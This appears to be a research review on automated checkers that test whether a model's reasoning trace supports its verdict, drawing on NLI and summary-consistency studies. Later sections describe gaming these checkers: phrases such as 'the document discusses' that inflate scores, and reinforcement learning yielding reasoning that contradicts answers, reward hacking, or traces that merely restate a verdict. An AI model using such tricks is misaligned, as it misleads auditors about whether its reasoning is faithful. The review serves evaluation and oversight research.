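If the system predicts five stars but its explanation reads like a two-star review, the coherence is 0.25. A one-star difference lowers coherence by only 0.25, so the explanation does not have to entail an exact score. *Curr-RLCER* then averages coherence with accuracy, which compares the prediction with the customer's real rating. An auditor should keep the two scores separate, because the average can obscure how well the explanation fits the prediction. If the system predicts one star and writes a scathing explanation, but the customer gave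 five, the coherence is 1 and the accuracy is 0, which average to 0.5.

NLI models have so far been used for a different purpose in this field. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, used one to test grounding, meaning whether customers' reviews support the explanations. They split the explanations and reviews into single statements and, much like SummaC, took the highest entailment score for each statement. They also had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, compare each statement with the whole reference text.

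Both methods gave all six recommender systems low scores but ranked them differently. For sports products, XRec had the highest precision when scored by Llama (32.9%) and the lowest when scored by the NLI model (9.7%). For mobile phones, NRT had the lowest precision with Llama (11.1%) and the highest with the NLI model (24.8%). Kabongo and Guigue think this happened because the NLI model was given only one pair of statements at a time. They also found Llama's scores more stable. Without human ratings of the same explanations, there is no way to tell which ranking is right. One of the six systems, CER, comes from Raczyński and colleagues and is designed to make explanations agree with ratings, but this evaluation did not test whether they do.

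### What fine-tuning taught the checkers

The credit study is the only one of the three main studies that trained checkers on pairs of reasons and verdicts. Wu and colleagues split the reasons into three parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other two. They compared three training methods. The one that needs the least compute adjusts only the model's last layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small additions to the model's weights, and full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The table gives the AUROC for reasons that support the wrong verdict.

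| Model | No fine-tuning | Last layer only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BART | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The encoders went from poor to nearly perfect after training on only about 1,200 examples, but they may not have learned to judge whether a conclusion follows from a reason. The annotators' rule depends only on whether the reason is favourable to the applicant and whether the verdict is. A model can apply that rule by learning which phrases about jobs, savings or debts are favourable, much as a sentiment classifier would, and comparing them with the verdict.

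Several details make this explanation plausible. All the reasons concern the same 100 applicants, described by the same set of attributes, so the test reasons closely resemble the training reasons. Wu and colleagues do not mention keeping all of an applicant's reasons on the same side of the training/test split. They also acknowledge that they did not compare the models with a simple keyword method, which would have shown how well a checker can perform using vocabulary alone.

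Training also changed which task was harder. Before training, every model in the study found it harder to check the link to the verdict than to check facts. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.95 on the link but only 0.77 on factual errors, and Gemma-2-9B reached 0.95 and 0.79. Checking a fact requires reading the applicant's description, whereas checking the link requires only one sentence and one of two labels. The training data also had more examples of bad reasons (329) than of factual errors (72), which may account for some of the difference.

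BART's result is harder to interpret. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when only the last layer changed, so the rest of the model must already have represented much of the relevant information. That information could be about how reasons bear on a verdict, but it could equally be about what is generally good or bad for a borrower.

Better tests would be easy to design. Researchers could leave every reason about employment out of the training data, then test the model only on those reasons. They could also state an unusual policy in the premise, such as that the bank lends only to people with no savings. A model that had learned inference would then accept "The applicant has no savings" as a reason for approval, while one that had only learned which attributes are favourable would reject it.

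*GRACE* offers somewhat broader evidence that training helps. Pham and colleagues found that small models can match larger ones after training on its 6,915 traces, which were labelled mainly by agreement among three language models. But the training and test questions come from the same four sources, so this result does not show that the skill carries over to new kinds of reasoning either.

A checker that has only learned which attributes are favourable could still be useful to a bank that audits a single type of decision. It would catch a model that cites a perfect payment record as a reason to reject someone. The bank would need several hundred labelled reasons to train the checker, and new ones whenever the lending policy changed.

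## Which ordinary features of reasoning lead the checkers astray?

A checker can pass a verdict that the trace does not support (a missed mismatch) or flag one that the trace does support (a false alarm). Traces often contain negations, figures, and options that the model considers and then drops, and any of these can mislead a checker. The examples below are invented.

| Feature | Trace | Verdict | Typical error |
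|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | "The landlord owes the tenant $400." | "The tenant owes the landlord $400." | Missed mismatch |
| Clues in the verdict's wording | Any | "Nobody is entitled to a refund." | Either |
| Negation | "The income is too low, and the policy is to lend only to people with enough income." | "The applicant should get no loan." | False alarm |
| Numbers and units | "Repayments may not exceed $9,000 a year. They would be $900 a month." | "The repayments are within the limit." | Either |
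| Unstated premise | "The applicant is 12 years old." | "The bank should reject this application." | Mostly false alarm |
| Several sentences needed | "The loan would cost $600 a month." (Nothing on what the applicant can spare.) | "The applicant can afford the loan." | Either |
| Dropped option | "If the applicant had missed a payment, the bank should reject this application. But there are no missed payments." | "The bank should reject this application." | Missed mismatch |
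| Hedge | "The applicant might meet both conditions." | "The applicant meets both conditions." | Either |
| Great length | Two reasons for approval, 3,000 words apart | "The bank should approve this application." | Mostly false alarm |

### Shared words

The landlord's trace and verdict contain the same words but mean opposite things. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether NLI models detect such differences. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but it entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs.

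Four NLI models of the time labeled nearly every sentence pair in HANS as entailment. BERT, then one of the best, got 0% right on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Linguists got 97% right on a sample of HANS.

The models had probably learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, because this shortcut worked in training. In MNLI, their training set, 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 break it. The shortcut can easily mislead a checker in an audit, because a trace that weighs approval against rejection contains every word of both verdicts.

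When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on the test, but the improvement did not always carry over to sentence types left out of training. When the only passives in the added examples were invalid, BERT got 0% of the valid passive sentences right, so it had apparently swapped one shortcut for another. BERT is now very old, and checkers such as MiniCheck train on harder examples, so they may not make these mistakes.

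### Clues in the verdict itself

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple text classifier that can often predict the label of an NLI example without seeing the premise. This works because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that hint at the label. One was using negation to write contradictions. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for them. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as providing for her family.

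*IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian NLI dataset paper, reports that models that see only the hypothesis reach about 62% accuracy on the MNLI dataset and 69% on the SNLI dataset. Guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%.

Such clues matter more in an audit than in a varied test, because the same few verdict sentences recur thousands of times. If the wording of "The bank should reject this application" pushes the checker toward predicting contradiction, every rejection gets a lower score, and the checker will flag sound rejections. Unsupported approvals will pass if the word "approve" pushes it toward entailment. The control run without the trace shows how much the two verdicts' scores differ before any reasoning is included.

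### Negation

Negative words are the best-known of these clues. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts a hypothesis as negated if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In its training split of MNLI, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments with a negated hypothesis. A model trained on this data is therefore trained on few examples of a negative statement that follows from its premise, and may well flag the verdict "The applicant should get no loan" as unsupported even when the trace fully supports it.

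Negation in the trace can cause false alarms too. Of the 261 MNLI examples that break the shared-words rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could handle these by predicting a contradiction whenever it sees that pattern. The running loan example fits the pattern, since the trace contains "has never missed a payment" and the verdict, "approve", has no negation.

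An auditor can avoid part of the problem by wording verdicts positively, for instance "reject" instead of "do not approve", but the negations in the trace are harder to avoid.

### Numbers and units

Early NLI models could hardly deal with quantities. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine of them, and on average they did no better than always choosing the most common label. A program that handled the numbers symbolically did 24.2% better than the best NLI model on numerical tests, but 8.1% worse on verbal reasoning.

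Numbers cause checkers both to miss mismatches and to raise false alarms, though recent evidence comes mainly from general language models. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) altered the numbers in real claims from fact-checking sites. Some edits made a true claim false, such as changing "5,000,000 dollars" to "fifty million dollars". GPT-5 accepted about 14% of these false claims. Other edits kept the claim true, such as replacing 25% with "between 20 and 30 percent". Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the true claims as originally written but only 44% of those with a range.

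In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tried to fix the problem through training. The table gives the accuracy on true claims and on versions edited so that the correct answer is "false". It shows four of the six kinds of edit covered by the average.

| Model | Original claims | Wrong number, as a word or digits | Wrong range | Minus sign added | Number blanked out | Average over edits |
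|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 39.2% | 17.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 86.4% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.3% | 8.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims | 95.8% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all edits too | 93.2% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 98.1% | 100% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's average understates its ability with numbers because the researchers count a claim with "####" in place of its number as false, although such a claim is impossible to verify. GPT-5.4 Pro was right 86% to 93% of the time on edits that put in a wrong value.

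The third row is more worrying for anyone who wants to train a checker. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the small model on true claims but left it accepting almost any claim, presumably because it had learned to match claims to evidence by topic. The credit study's checkers looked nearly perfect after fine-tuning, but their test cases resembled their training data. A bank that trains its own checker should also test it on altered figures.

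Training on altered numbers worked, but mostly for the kinds of alteration included in the training data. The model got only 13.4% of blanked-out numbers right when it hadn't trained on any, and 62.0% of changes between words and digits when it hadn't trained on those. Approximations such as "about 1,200 dollars" were an exception, as it got 97.8% of them right even without training on them.

Units add another difficulty. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes models' comparisons to separate rules of thumb for the number and the unit. These can conflict when the smaller number has the shorter period or the larger unit. In the table's example, 900 is less than 9,000, but $900 a month is $10,800 a year, so a checker that compares only the numbers would pass the verdict.

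### Premises that the trace leaves out

"The applicant is 12 years old" is enough reason for any loan officer to reject a loan, because it is common knowledge that banks do not lend to children. A checker that relies only on stated premises wrongly flags the rejection as unsupported, because the trace does not include that rule. Adding the bank's policy to the premise helps only if the policy mentions age.

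Even people sometimes disagree about whether a missing premise matters. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 cases from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found at least 159 with a debatable label. In about a fifth of those, the answer depended on knowledge missing from the document. One statement called a football club the "Red Devils" where the article had "United". A model connected the two names and accepted the statement, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might not. In another tenth, the answer depended on numerical precision, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000".

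A checker can also wrongly accept a conclusion when a premise is missing. NLI labels record what people usually infer, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy". A model trained on such labels could learn common fallacies along with good inferences. Suppose that, according to a trace, everyone who defaulted last year had recently changed jobs, and so has this applicant. "The applicant will default" doesn't follow, but it sounds plausible enough that a checker might accept it. This concern is based on the training data rather than on a measured error rate.

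### Conclusions that need several sentences

Reading the whole trace at once should let a checker combine several reasons, but it can read everything and still not use it.

*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with statements from Wikipedia whose supporting sentences annotators had marked. The researchers kept the statements that need at least two sentences of support, then deleted sentences from the document until no complete set of support remained. A checker that combines the evidence should accept a statement with the full document and reject it with the shortened one. The percentages below are calculated from the two rates the paper reports.

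| Checker | Supported statements accepted with the full document | Share of those still accepted after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 82% |
| MiniCheck, T5 version | 78% | 63% |
| FactCG, T5 version | 71% | 54% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 71% | 66% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa version | 45% | 46% |

MiniCheck's training included documents with a necessary sentence left out, yet in most cases it failed to detect the omission. In the loan example, it might accept that the applicant can afford the loan when the text gives only the loan's cost. It also rejected 22% of the statements that had full support.

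Easy training examples may be part of the reason. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to count how many connected facts each claim relies on. In the half of MiniCheck's synthetic data that comes from real documents, 71% of the claims rely on only one, compared with 43% to 51% of the supported claims in a collection of real model output. FactCG adds training claims that link several facts, many of them three or four. This helped the T5 version, but the RoBERTa version improved partly by rejecting more claims overall, including over half of the supported ones.

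Seo and colleagues also found that MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker, fell further behind a reasoning model on complex cases. On statements from LLM-AggreFact, it had a macro-F1 of 82.0, close to the 85.4 of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that they gave worked examples. On statements from *CoverBench* (2024), a collection of complex claims whose sources average about 3,500 tokens, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. An ordinary NLI model had scored only 43.7 in CoverBench's own tests, where guessing gives 50. These sources are both long and complicated, so the scores do not show whether length or complexity causes more trouble.

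More demanding training data narrowed the gap. Seo and colleagues had a language model chain facts together across Wikipedia articles, then remove some of the articles or change details to create unsupported statements. Adding 25,200 of these examples to a small checker's training raised its score on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0 and on another multi-step benchmark from 75.6 to 81.0.

### Dropped options and hedges

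Traces often contain conclusions that the model never adopts. The evidence on how NLI models handle these is indirect. The closest is again from HANS, which includes sentences with "if" and "or". Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT always wrongly inferred that the lawyer danced, and about half the time that the doctor resigned. In the bank example, "the bank should reject this application" is also the consequence in an "if" sentence, so a checker that made BERT's error would treat it as a stated conclusion and pass the verdict.

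HANS tests only single sentences, so it does not cover a conclusion that the model retracts a sentence later with "But wait".

Long texts also tend to agree with a verdict in some respects and disagree in others. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, propose giving the checker a question that specifies which respect matters. For example, "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park", but the two agree if the question is where Jack is. The language models they tested did worse without the question. Even with it, no method scored above 83% on any of the four datasets. Label errors explain part of the shortfall, since the researchers' spot checks found only 76% to 94% of the labels correct.

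In an audit, adding the question "What should the bank decide?" to the checker's input might stop it from reacting to a stray contradiction about interest rates. It would not help when the reasoning considers an option and then drops it, because the abandoned conclusion and the final one answer the same question.

Hedges can cause both missed mismatches and false alarms. A checker that ignores "might" treats a possibility as a finding and misses the mismatch. A strict checker raises false alarms on cautious but sound traces, because a model that must choose a verdict often chooses one it has only called likely. Training seems to help with missed mismatches. After McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT, it could tell words like "certainly" from words like "probably" at the start of a sentence, even though the training data excluded those sentence types.

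### Traces longer than the checker's input

Many checkers cannot process a long trace at once. FactCG, for example, splits a document into chunks of 400 to 550 tokens and keeps the highest score. This can cause a false alarm when a verdict depends on two reasons in different chunks, because neither chunk fully supports it. It can also hide a mismatch when the trace retracts a conclusion in a different chunk, because the chunk containing the conclusion still supports a verdict based on it.

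Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested MiniCheck, AlignScore, the two versions of SummaC, BARTScore and UniEval on long texts. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval uses a version of T5 to answer yes-or-no questions about the summary's quality. The texts were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. Average source length ranged from about 6,100 tokens for the stories to 14,700 for the sets of papers.

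To fit these sources into the checkers, the researchers retrieved the K source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and added w neighbouring sentences on either side. If s is the summary sentence, d₁ to d_K are the resulting snippets and M is the checker, then

score(s) = max M(s, dₖ), over k = 1 to K

The summary's score is the average over its sentences. A verdict is one sentence, so its score would again be a single maximum.

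GPT-4o then rewrote each summary in seven ways that were meant to preserve the facts. A reliable checker should give the original and the rewritten summary about the same score. These are the average scores for the court judgments:

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Synonyms | Less varied words | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
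| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

MiniCheck and UniEval were the steadiest on six of the seven edits. AlignScore was much less stable on legal text, where a paraphrase alone lowered its average from 0.52 to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, many sound summaries would fail just because of their wording. AlignScore's average changed by at most 0.07 on the stories and the papers.

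The "negated" summaries were supposed to use logically equivalent negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". These changes roughly halved MiniCheck and UniEval scores in all three collections. For the stories, MiniCheck fell from 0.56 to 0.30 and UniEval from 0.68 to 0.32. For the papers, MiniCheck fell from 0.32 to 0.19 and UniEval from 0.73 to 0.32.

However, many of these summaries were probably not equivalent. When the researchers compared them with the originals, an NLI model marked 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a negated sentence can look wrong alone but still fit the meaning of the whole summary. NLI models also tend to predict contradictions wherever there is a negation. But in the example they print, "Data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid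 dynamics" has become "do not learn", which is false. Some of the drop is therefore correct behaviour. AlignScore barely changed on the negated summaries of the papers (0.21 before, 0.20 after), which could mean that it missed real errors.

The researchers also measured each summary sentence's average similarity to every sentence in the source. For the judgments and the stories, scores fell as this similarity rose. A sentence that resembles much of the source is often general, with its evidence scattered across many places. For the papers, many checkers' scores rose with similarity instead, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the lower scores as lower reliability, but they had no human labels to confirm this.

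The experiment used only summaries, so applying its results to reasoning traces is an inference, but a reasonable one, because long traces share the features that caused problems. A model may state a reason early, reword it after checking a calculation, and use it again much later. It also uses many negations to rule out alternatives. The verdict is very general, so a sentence like "The bank should approve this application" resembles nearly everything in a trace about that application.

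*RedStar* (2025) offers some evidence from actual traces, though the judge was a language model, OpenAI's o1-mini. It did poorly at finding errors in long solutions to hard problems, even though the procedure first extracted a compact version of each solution.

### What helps with long inputs

Larger windows raised most scores in the study by Mujahid and colleagues. AlignScore's average for the court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the window grew from no neighbouring sentences to two on each side. MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but zero-shot SummaC's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. MiniCheck averaged 0.84 in the main tests, where it read the full document. People wrote these summaries, so the higher scores are probably more accurate, but without labels we can't tell whether a checker became more accurate or just more lenient.

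Using human labels, Zhong and Litman (2025) found in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* that splitting a long summary into sentences and averaging the scores raised MiniCheck's average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.68 on five collections. By contrast, Tang and colleagues saw a slight loss when they split single claims into separate facts. Neither kind of splitting helps much with a verdict, which is usually already one short sentence.

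Zhong and Litman also used the structure of the argument. Their method relies on a parser that turns a text into a tree of clauses, linked by relations such as contrast or condition. It makes two changes:

- It weights the summary's sentences. If sᵢ is a sentence's score, xᵢ measures its prominence in the tree and x̄ is the average prominence, the score becomes sᵢ^(1 + x̄ − xᵢ). For a sentence 0.3 below average, 0.80 becomes 0.75. A second exponent lowers the scores of sentences with a complicated structure.
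- It cuts the source where the tree branches, instead of after a fixed number of words.

The weighting hardly changed the averages, and it is irrelevant to a one-sentence verdict. Cutting along the tree had larger but inconsistent effects. The AUROC of sentence-by-sentence MiniCheck rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on scientific papers but fell from 0.58 to 0.45 on sets of news articles. On 50 summaries of legal opinions, MiniCheck improved from 0.61 to 0.69 while AlignScore dropped from 0.74 to 0.59. Cutting a reasoning trace this way could keep a retraction with the conclusion it retracts, but an auditor would first have to test the method on traces of the same kind.

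Mujahid and colleagues suggest a further remedy, training checkers on differently worded texts with the same meaning, but they did not try it. Judging by the experiments with HANS and with altered numbers, this would help most with the kinds of rewording in the training data.

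## Can a score be raised without better support for the verdict?

A checker's score should rise only when the verdict gains support. If adding a few words can raise the score without adding support, a high score is weak evidence that the reasoning supports the verdict, and a model trained to get high scores may learn to add those words. Researchers first looked for this weakness by editing summaries. Several groups have since used consistency scores to train models, which is a much harder test of a checker because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

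### Edits that reverse the meaning

The earliest of these tests checked whether scores stay high after an edit removes the support. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, read 140 cases that the entailment checker FactCC got wrong, then wrote four programs to imitate common causes of these errors. One program swaps a word for its opposite, so that guests wait for a show to "end" instead of "commence". Another changes numbers and dates, and a third swaps names. The fourth deletes a clause, which should leave the rest of the sentence true. They ran the programs on six collections of statements to produce 24 test sets for six checkers, all now outdated.

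On summaries collected by FactCC's developers, the six checkers caught only 13% to 46% of the statements in which a word had been replaced with its opposite. This matters for audits because a reversed verdict differs from the right one in a single word, such as "reject" instead of "approve".

Training on edited examples helped a great deal. The table gives the accuracy of FactCC when trained on half of its original data, and when trained on that half plus 34,912 edited examples.

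| Statements tested | Without edited examples | With edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Opposite word | 9.0% | 80.5% |
| Changed number or date | 52.2% | 87.0% |
| Changed name | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| Clause deleted | 86.1% | 96.7% |

The unedited row doesn't show the difference between the two versions, so a metric can do well on ordinary summaries and still have a serious weakness. However, the test edits were of the same kinds as the training edits, so the gain may not extend to other kinds, as with HANS and the altered numbers.

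### Cases where surface features mislead

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested the newer checkers QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. They also prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, to score summaries.

They began by training a small neural network to predict human labels from crude features alone, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, how many of its words are new, and how much shorter it is. They then sorted the test summaries by how well this classifier did:

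- Easy: the classifier was right and reasonably confident.
- Medium: the classifier was unsure, whether right or wrong.
- Hard: the classifier was wrong and reasonably confident.

All six checkers did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply on the medium cases. The other four dropped less on those but still did poorly on the hard ones.

This suggests that the checkers rely partly on the same crude features. But some of the drop may come from labelling errors. A summary that looks faithful on every crude measure but is labelled "inconsistent" is more likely than most to be mislabelled, and the sorting puts all such summaries in the hard group.

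### Harmless edits and real corrections

A good checker should score a summary higher after someone corrects its errors, and about the same after someone only rewords it. Ramprasad and Wallace took faulty summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible, and compared the corrections' effect on the score with that of harmless edits written by a GPT-4 model. They spot-checked the harmless edits but did not read them all.

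QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not score the corrected summaries higher. For all the checkers except QuestEval and the GPT judge, copying an irrelevant sentence from the source into a faulty summary often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. This can happen when a checker averages sentence scores. The loan summary with the invented house scored 0.65 on zero-shot SummaC. Adding a copied sentence that scores 0.97 raises the average to 0.73 without removing the invented house.

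Of the six metrics, only the GPT judge consistently gave higher scores after corrections and mostly kept them unchanged after harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewording introduced a negation, and also when documents were long.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) tested five leading metrics on 11 datasets and found that they disagree with one another and are biased against heavily paraphrased text. A model could therefore raise its score by copying phrases instead of paraphrasing them.

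### Phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each checker and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Appending them to a summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a real correction. This gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by small models such as Llama-7B and those by GPT-4 or Gemini. The GPT judge's scores hardly changed.

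The paper gives one example for each of the four checkers, chosen because the effect is striking. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the plain average of the two separate scores.

| Checker | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
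| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Averaging over sentences would account for the whole increase in the UniEval and MiniCheck scores, and taking the lowest sentence score instead would prevent it. The increases for SummaC-Conv and AlignScore are too large to result from averaging.

One objection is that nobody writes summaries like these, so they are out of distribution, or unlike anything the checkers were built for. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers offer these metrics as measures of consistency between any document and any summary, so it is unclear what "in distribution" would mean. The reply is convincing for audits of reasoning, since traces and verdicts are already unlike the news summaries used to train many checkers.

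However, these tests all changed the summary, and in an audit the verdict takes the summary's place. If the auditor turns each verdict into a fixed sentence, such as "The bank should reject this application", the model can't append anything to it. But the model still writes the whole trace, which serves as the source. The obvious way to raise a score through the trace is to state the verdict in it, with or without reasons.

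### When the judge already knows the answer

The GPT judge had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia-based articles, some accurate and some altered to support a false claim. For each article, the judge scored one summary that the article supported and one that it did not. When the article had been altered, the unsupported summary was factually true.

The judge gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases when the articles were accurate and in about 3% when they were altered. The average gap between the two scores was also smaller with the altered articles. The judge seems to have relied partly on what it had learned in training instead of on the article.

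The judge's low error rate of 3% comes from a test that only required it to rank two summaries, which is easier than deciding whether a single summary has support. Like a reader that answers from its own knowledge, such a judge could also miss a mismatch when the model's answer is right but its reasoning supports a different one. This is less likely with loan decisions, because no judge can have learned from its training whether a particular applicant has missed a payment.

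### Rewarding consistency during training

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers with a reward and trains the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, so the reasoning can stop supporting the answer without lowering the reward. In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on multiple-choice questions from a Chinese law exam. Its accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer, from 7% to 31%.

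Several groups have tried to prevent this by adding a reward for the reasoning. *SAIL-RL* has a language-model judge give three marks of 0 or 1, for logic, for factual grounding and for consistency between reasoning and answer. The total reward is

R = 0.9 × (J × T × A) + 0.1 × F

Here T is the average of the three marks, and A is 1 if the answer is correct. J is 1 if the model chose correctly between reasoning at length and answering directly, and F is 1 if the format is correct. Because the terms are multiplied, a wrong answer gets at most 0.1, however consistent it is. But a correct answer that fails only on consistency still gets 0.7, so the penalty for inconsistency is moderate.

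Multiplying the three marks to set the reward raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with rewarding answers alone. Consistency stayed almost perfect during training, but it collapsed in the model rewarded only for answers. When the researchers added the marks instead, which lets a correct answer make up for poor reasoning, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from 49.4% to 46.1%. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

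*AutoRubric* rewards agreement indirectly. The model writes eight solutions to each training problem. If more than three reach the right answer, a language model lists the steps that the correct solutions have in common, usually three or four. During training, a judge counts how many of these steps a new solution contains, and the reward combines the fraction present with a mark for the correct answer.

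Lin and colleagues use a test similar to the one in which a reader sees the trace without the verdict and states the conclusion reached in the trace. Their reader, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, lists the options endorsed in the reasoning. They penalize the response if the list is empty or differs from the final answer.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to using a summary checker as a reward. They fine-tuned a small entailment model on about 72,000 examples. The premise is the question plus the reasoning, and the hypothesis is "The final answer is", followed by the answer. The checker's labels matched GPT-5's 87% of the time overall, but only 81% on mathematics.

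The table compares models rewarded only for answers with models that also received the added reward. For *CLARity*, it shows the version without the separate changes to the training questions, and for *CORA*, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method and test | Inconsistent, answer reward only | Inconsistent, added reward | Accuracy, answer reward only | Accuracy, added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
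| *AutoRubric*, mathematics with images | Over 20% | About 10% | 53.8% (five tests) | 55.3% (five tests) |
| *CLARity*, law | 30.7% | 6.2% | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| *CLARity*, medicine | 18.7% | 10.7% | 63.6% | 62.3% |
| *CORA*, mathematics with images | 15.8% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| *CORA*, visual puzzles | 16.3% | 3.4% | 76.1% | 76.6% |

Inconsistency fell in every row, although accuracy did not always rise. But the rewards do not always reduce inconsistency. Cao and colleagues tested four models on five benchmarks, and inconsistency increased in three of the 20 combinations. In the worst case, the inconsistency of a model with 2 billion parameters rose from 47% to 55% on mathematics, and its accuracy fell.

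### Reasoning to the verdict or restating it

A lower rate of inconsistency does not show that the reasoning has improved. Suppose a model argues for approving a loan and then rejects it. Training could remove the mismatch in any of these ways:

| What changes | Do the trace and verdict now agree? | Do the reasons now support the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict becomes "approve" | Yes | Yes |
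| The trace invents a missed payment and argues for rejection | Yes | Yes, but one of them is false |
| The trace keeps its reasons but ends with "so reject" | Yes, if the checker looks only at the conclusion | No |
| The trace shrinks to "This application should be rejected" | Yes | There are no reasons |

Rewarding agreement alone does not favour the first of these over the others. *CORA*'s checker is vulnerable to the last two because GPT-5 labelled the checker's training examples by extracting the conclusion of the reasoning and comparing it with the answer. A trace that states the answer without justifying it counts as consistent under that rule.

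Lin and colleagues observed a case close to the one in the last row. When they left out the short first stage of their method, which rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, the responses became much shorter and a language-model judge rated their quality lower. The model increasingly gave a general argument without discussing the options, even on questions that needed detailed analysis. The reasoning also became more superficial when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter reader with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which detected only 40% of inconsistencies.

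The full method shows signs of real improvement. Professionals who had passed the relevant exams rated 50 responses on a five-point scale. The average correctness score was 3.5, up from 3.3 with ordinary training, and the average score for professional knowledge rose by the same amount. These gains are small, as is the sample, and the full method also includes the changes to the training questions.

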